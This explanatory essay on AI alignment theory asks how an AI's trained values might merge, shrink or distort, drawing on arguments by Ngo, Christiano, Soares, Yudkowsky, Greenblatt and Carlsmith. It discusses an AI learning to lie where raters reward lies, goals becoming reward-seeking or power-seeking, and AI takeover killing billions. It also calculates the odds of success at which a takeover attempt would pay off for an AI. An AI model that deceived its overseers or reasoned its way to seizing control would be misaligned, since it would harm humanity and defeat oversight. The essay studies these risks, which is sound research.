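Suppose the record contains 10,000 assertions, and the two values disagree about ten of them. In training, human raters caught the assistant lying in six of the ten cases and rewarded the lie in the other four, so it learned to tell the truth in the six and lie in the four. If every wrong prediction adds 5 bits to the description, the errors add 20 bits for a goal of honesty and 30 for a goal of appearing honest. Honesty then gives the shorter description unless it takes at least 10 more bits to state than appearing honest does. Including both goals would save at most 30 bits, and stating either one probably takes more than that.

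More training protects a good value only if it usually rewards that value over the alternative when the two disagree. With 100 times as many decisions in the same proportions, honesty fits the record better than appearing honest does by 1,000 bits, so the length of its description hardly matters. But if the raters had caught four lies and rewarded six, the longer record would favour appearing honest by the same 1,000 bits.

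When honesty and appearing honest fit almost equally well, the system adopts whichever is shorter to describe, and that could be either one. Honesty may be shorter because it involves only what is true, while appearing honest involves an observer and what that observer can check. But an assistant that learned from people's approval may already have a detailed concept of what they approve of, which would let it describe appearing honest briefly.

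One imitation can also replace several good values. The goal "win users' approval" would produce most of the same behaviour as honesty, tact and not exploiting people in distress. In the earlier worked example, those three values took 3,260 bits to state, while a goal about approval might take 60. But "care about the people you deal with" could cover the same three values about as briefly. The agent could merge its values into either goal, and its ordinary behaviour would look much the same.

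Such changes can also reverse. *Value systematization* suggests that a constant force pushes models back towards good values, based on Ngo's point that a hidden goal may disappear if it rarely affects behaviour. But that force may not act in time, because an AI may not begin to systematize until a new situation prompts it to. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises, perhaps sincerely, to govern well, but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

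### Six ways the values could merge

Ngo lists six possible results for an AI with a mixture of values, without giving probabilities. He describes two of the results as helpful, presumably benevolence and doing what the human would have wanted.

| Values the AI starts with | Goal they might become |
|---|---|
| Emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
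| Curiosity, access to more tools, or stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Human morality and coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience and human morality | Doing what the human would have wanted in some idealised setting |
| Obedience and appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |
| Getting high reward | Maximising some kind of molecular squiggle |

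Obedience appears in two rows with very different results. It becomes an attempt to work out what people would really want when combined with human morality, but a pursuit of reward when combined with a wish to appear trustworthy. So a developer who has successfully instilled obedience still can't tell which goal it will become without knowing what else the AI values.

The helpful results are also ambiguous. An AI with the goal of "benevolence towards other agents" might weigh people and AIs equally, so people's interests could count for very little if AIs came to outnumber them a million to one. "What the human would have wanted" depends on which human and which idealised setting the AI imagines. For example, an assistant that imagines its user calmer and better informed may respect him more than one that imagines him agreeing with it.

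Reward might not last as a final goal. During training, an AI can tell fairly well what earns reward, but once training ends it has no clear way to extend the goal to new situations. Ngo therefore expects further systematization to favour goals that are well defined in more contexts. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that an AI could instead care about the reward it would get if developers included the current episode in its training data. Ngo thinks this goal is too messy to be stable because, for example, developers might train several versions of the model on different episodes, or the AI's actions might determine whether they use an episode.

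### Whether a trace of kindness is likely

An AI whose main goal had nothing to do with people might still keep a trace of kindness. Christiano and Soares have argued at length about whether to expect this. Christiano used "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist, and he was discussing tiny amounts of it. He gave an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and objected only to the confident claim that an AI would care too little to spare anyone.

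His main evidence was that people kill cows for food but also care a little about what cows want, and usually wouldn't kill them for an insignificant gain. He thought humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources protecting the preferences of weak agents. People are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he found it strange to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind than people are.

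He added that an AI with messy preferences has many chances to end up with some kindness. Suppose an AI has 10,000 independent preferences, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kind. It has about a 63% chance of having at least one kind preference. If the preferences are so closely related that either all are kind or none are, the chance is only 1 in 10,000.

Distillation weakens Christiano's argument if it happens before the AI makes its most important decisions. If an AI condenses 10,000 preferences, only one of them kind, into two without favouring the kind one, there is only about a 0.02% chance that either is kind. The argument is therefore much stronger if Ruthenis is right that a capable agent keeps nearly all its values.

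Christiano also argued that almost nothing selects against a trace of kindness, since it uses so few resources. This seems right about competition for resources, but an agent with a cap on its goal could still drop a preference that rarely changes its decisions.

Competition might also matter if AIs build many generations of successors. One participant in a later discussion expected each generation to favour systems better at seizing resources, gradually eroding small concerns. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that an AI can pursue long-term power as a means and still have a small concern for people. The concern would become a serious handicap only in a race so fierce that protecting people took a lot of resources, for instance if industry were about to boil the oceans.

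People who doubt that AIs will be kind often point to peculiarities of human history, such as living among relatives, trading favours and understanding others through empathy. Christiano thought a long list of such causes made human kindness less surprising, because many small factors tend to average out. He thought an AI would have its own list, since training teaches it to imitate kind people and developers reward it for seeming kind. He was partly convinced by the objection that evolution shaped people while they were much less intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He agreed that the AI would eventually stop being kind if kindness were a significant liability in that training.

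### What "satisfying their preferences" could mean

Soares granted that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough for people to enjoy a good future if the AI cared about them in precisely the right way, but he doubted that it would care in that way. If an AI satisfied people's preferences by granting every wish, only the most careful people might come through unharmed. It could judge people's preferences by what they say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after long reflection. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's present preferences includes letting the baby grow up.

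He also doubted that people have the kind of kindness Christiano described. If he could satisfy the preferences of all the fish for $5, he might do it, but he would rather spend the $5 helping the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. An AI with a slight concern for people might similarly find that changing them a little served its other values better and took no more resources. Having a small budget for people would then not protect them as they are now, because the AI would use it on the altered people.

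Christiano replied that a helper who sees that the creatures dislike the help can try something else. Most people would ask the creatures, learn that they don't want to die, and leave them alive. They wouldn't need a theory of what the creatures would want after perfect reflection. Soares had a slower process in mind, in which people accept each step but end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. His example was teenagers who might commit themselves permanently to a foolish philosophy if they had the power to.

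The exchange led Soares to give somewhat more credit to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people alive and change them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. He and Christiano still disagreed about whether human-style respect for others is a natural form for a slight concern to take, or one unusual form among many. The idea of asking before helping may seem simple to people because they already share so much with those they help.

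Another participant, Oliver Habryka, expected that the concept of kindness would not survive reflection. People once cared about the gods in the sky, and many stopped when they decided that no such beings existed, without feeling that they had become less caring. An AI might likewise conclude that "existing weak agents" isn't a meaningful category, or that it should care equally about beings that don't exist yet. Christiano and Greenblatt objected that this argument seemed to imply that people who reflected long enough would also let humanity die out in favour of something better, which both found implausible.

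Yudkowsky and Soares return to this question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever its training text mentions. Even if it acquired a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", they expect its other preferences to distort that one. People who want to conserve nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, or parasites that cause agony, if they had the means, and an AI that wanted to conserve people might similarly change them to suit its other preferences.

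Yudkowsky and Soares's other possibilities include digitising everyone to save space, enforcing the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, and counting nematodes as people. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. The list doesn't show how likely each bad interpretation is, and a model trained on human writing would know that people reject most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could understand the right interpretation, but they doubt that current training methods would make the AI care about it.

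People who care about a friend don't usually want to take the friend apart and build a better one, which offers some hope. But one commenter argued that people learned over thousands of years to care well for others, largely because the people they cared for could object. Users and raters can object while developers are training an AI. If the AI later became powerful enough to ignore them, it would have to rely on what it had already learned.

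### What sparing the Earth would cost

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) argues that an AI without kindness would not spare the Earth just because the solar system is so large. A very capable AI might surround the Sun with collectors, and leaving a gap for the Earth would give up only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Without that gap or a replacement for the light, the Earth's surface would freeze within months.

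Yudkowsky compared asking an AI to spare the sunlight that reaches the Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to pay. Whether an AI would spare people likewise depends almost entirely on whether it wants to. If it did, keeping them alive would take very little of the solar system's energy. A person uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Supplying that energy as food would take more sunlight, but still a very small share.

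Yudkowsky's conclusion is compatible with Christiano's. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI gives people no weight at all, it won't spare them just because doing so would take few resources. Christiano argues that an AI will quite possibly give them a little weight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares sets a stricter condition for people to survive. Horses survived the arrival of cars because some people enjoy having them around, but an AI would have to enjoy having people around more than it enjoyed whatever it could build from the same material.

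An AI could have reasons to kill people besides wanting the sunlight they use. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says that burning the Earth's plants and animals would give an AI a quick burst of energy. By his rough recollection, a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. A slightly faster start could let the AI reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range. People might also fight back or build a rival AI, and killing them would prevent that.

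These other drawbacks help explain how Greenblatt can expect many deaths without expecting everyone to die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he argues that a takeover would probably kill a large fraction of people but that literal extinction is unlikely, at about 25%, though he calls the subject very speculative. An AI with a trace of kindness could still kill billions of people while struggling for control, when sparing them might make it lose, and then protect the survivors once they were no longer a threat.

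### The form of the goal

Whether a small surviving value is enough depends on how the goal combines it with the main aim. Suppose the main aim is linear in resources, so that each additional unit is worth as much as the one before, and that using all the available resources for it is worth 1. Sparing humanity takes a ten-billionth of those resources. If sparing humanity has a fixed value of a millionth, the AI compares

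1 with 1 − 0.0000000001 + 0.000001

The total is higher if the AI spares humanity, because the value gained is 10,000 times the value lost. So an AI that cares about people only a millionth as much as about everything else would leave them alone.

However, if kindness is also linear, the AI gets the highest total by spending nothing on it, because each unit of resources is worth 1 when spent on the main aim and a millionth when spent on kindness. Raising the weight of kindness to 0.99 would make no difference. A reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and who has no taste for variety. She buys only peaches, rather than making 1% of her purchases apples.

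With diminishing returns, a small weight gets a small share. Suppose the AI wants to maximise

(1 − w) log(1 − k) + w log k

where k is the share of resources it spends on kindness and w is the weight of kindness. The best choice is k = w. If w is a millionth, people get a millionth of all resources, which is over 2,000 times the Earth's share of sunlight.

If distillation removes kindness altogether, the system gives it zero weight and won't sacrifice even the smallest amount of anything else for it. Distillation could therefore be fatal if it reduces a weight from a millionth to zero, even though reducing one from a thousandth to a millionth may do no harm. This is why the earlier example of lossy compression, in which the smallest quantity received no bits at all, is worrying.

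| How the goal treats kindness | What people get |
|---|---|
| A fixed value of a millionth, with a linear main aim | They survive, at a cost of a ten-billionth |
| Linear, like the main aim, but with a smaller weight | Nothing |
| A weight of a millionth, with logarithmic returns on both | A millionth of all resources |
| A weight of zero | Nothing, however little it would cost |
| A rule against killing, with the main aim otherwise | Safety from being killed, but no claim on resources |

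The effect of a fixed value also depends on what it is fixed relative to. Suppose an AI values sparing humanity at a millionth of one star's resources, then learns that it could reach 10²⁰ stars. Sparing humanity would delay its expansion and put a billionth of those stars, or 10¹¹, out of reach. The value it placed on people is now far too small to justify the delay. If it had instead valued people at a millionth of whatever it could reach, they would be worth 10¹⁴ stars to it, and it would accept the delay.

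Greenblatt meant the relative kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of its resources for people even after learning how rich it was. He thought this was a natural way to care slightly. His critic thought it was natural for people but a poor fit for AI agents in general. An assistant that writes "care a little about people" into its goal hasn't settled whether it means this kind of caring, and nothing in its past decisions would have forced it to.

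Yudkowsky argues that an AI would want all the sunlight even if most of its values were modest. If training gave it a hundred values, at least one of them could probably always benefit from a little more energy. That value would make the AI want the resources, but it need not outweigh a fixed concern for people. Suppose the open-ended value makes up 1% of what the AI cares about and its other values are already satisfied. The AI would then lose only a trillionth of its total value by leaving people a ten-billionth of all resources, so even a concern for people worth a hundred-billionth of that total would protect them.

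An agent that uses conditional rules doesn't make these comparisons. In the if-else compromise that Kokotajlo describes, an AI could follow "never kill anyone" wherever the rule applies and pursue its main aim everywhere else. More stars wouldn't make it more willing to kill, because it doesn't weigh the rule against its main aim. But a weighted compromise can permit killing once the stakes are high enough, even if it has ruled killing out in a million ordinary decisions.

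Conditional rules fail in other ways. An AI that may not kill could still stop people from having children and wait for them to die out. A rule such as "be kind to the user you are talking to" might survive distillation word for word but never apply again, because the AI no longer has users. The assistant's protection of people in distress could fail in the same way, since it has applied only in conversations. A system with both weights and rules would be safer than a system with only one of them, because high stakes can override a weight, and a rule's wording may not cover every situation.

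### Whether a slightly wrong value is worth much

The surviving values discussed so far were the right ones, even if they were weak. A value might also survive with plenty of weight but in a slightly altered form. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the worry that this would be nearly as bad as losing the value. Carlsmith uses *value fragility* for the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other.

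The usual argument is that two measures can agree about ordinary options and disagree about extreme ones. Suppose an AI scores possible futures by their true value to people plus an error, and picks the future with the highest score. True value and error each follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the AI searches 1,000 futures, the one it picks has a true value of about 2.3 on average. If it searches a million, the average rises to about 3.4. The errors make the AI's choices somewhat worse, but more searching still helps people.

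Now suppose that one future in 100,000 also has an enormous positive error, in the hundreds. A search of 1,000 futures has a 99% chance of missing all of these, and people do as well as before. A search of a million finds about ten, and the AI picks the one with the largest error. On average, that future's true value is no better than that of one chosen at random, so stronger optimisation has made the result worse even though the AI's values are the same.

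For the assistant, the altered value might be that users say they feel well treated. In a conversation, the best way to achieve this is usually to treat them well. If the assistant could reshape society, it might do better by creating people who are pleased with anything. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives a related example, in which an AI has every human value except a liking for novelty, and repeats the same best day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that outcome, but use it to show that partial alignment isn't the same as having all human values at a low weight.

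Fragility doesn't hold for every pair of values. Carlsmith points out that someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be content with a future that a paperclip maximiser has optimised. People who mainly want to avoid suffering would be satisfied with most futures that contain none, including a universe of rocks. Fragility also fails if one agent gives some weight to how well things go by the other's standards, so even a small amount of kindness in Christiano's sense could limit the damage from a mistake elsewhere in the goal.

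It is also uncertain how much optimisation it takes for small errors in an AI's values to lead to bad outcomes. Comparing human values with paperclips makes fragility look more certain than it is, because the two are so different. Carlsmith finds it much less clear when an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly wrong concepts of all three, would diverge badly from one with the right concepts. He thinks the case for fragility still rests mainly on examples and on abstract arguments about extremes, and that neither shows when to expect it. The result of the calculation above depended entirely on whether rare futures with enormous errors exist, and nobody knows how common they are among the options open to a very capable AI.

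The remaining good values could also matter before an AI has much power, by affecting whether it tries to take over. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and leaving people in charge is worth v. On average, the AI gains by trying only if its chance of success exceeds v. If it cares only about something people would never produce, v might be 0.01, and a 2% chance of success would be enough. If it also cares about doing its work well and being honest with people, v might be 0.9, and it would need more than a 90% chance. Values too distorted to produce a good future by themselves could still make the AI fairly content with a future that people run.

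The form of the main aim also matters. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that developers should train such systems to be very risk averse, pay them for their work, and enable people to sign credible contracts with them. Suppose people offer an AI 1% of all resources if it cooperates. If the AI values resources linearly, the offer is worth 0.01, and it does better by attempting a takeover whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%. If it values a share r of resources at √r, so that each addition matters less than the one before, the offer is worth 0.1, and it does better by attempting a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 10%.

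None of this helps much if taking over is nearly certain to succeed. As Carlsmith notes, even an AI that would get 99% of what it wants from a human-run world could take over for the last 1%. A value that counts against the takeover itself could still stop it, such as a refusal to kill, deceive or seize control without consent. The refusal would be enough only if it ruled out every method of takeover open to the AI.
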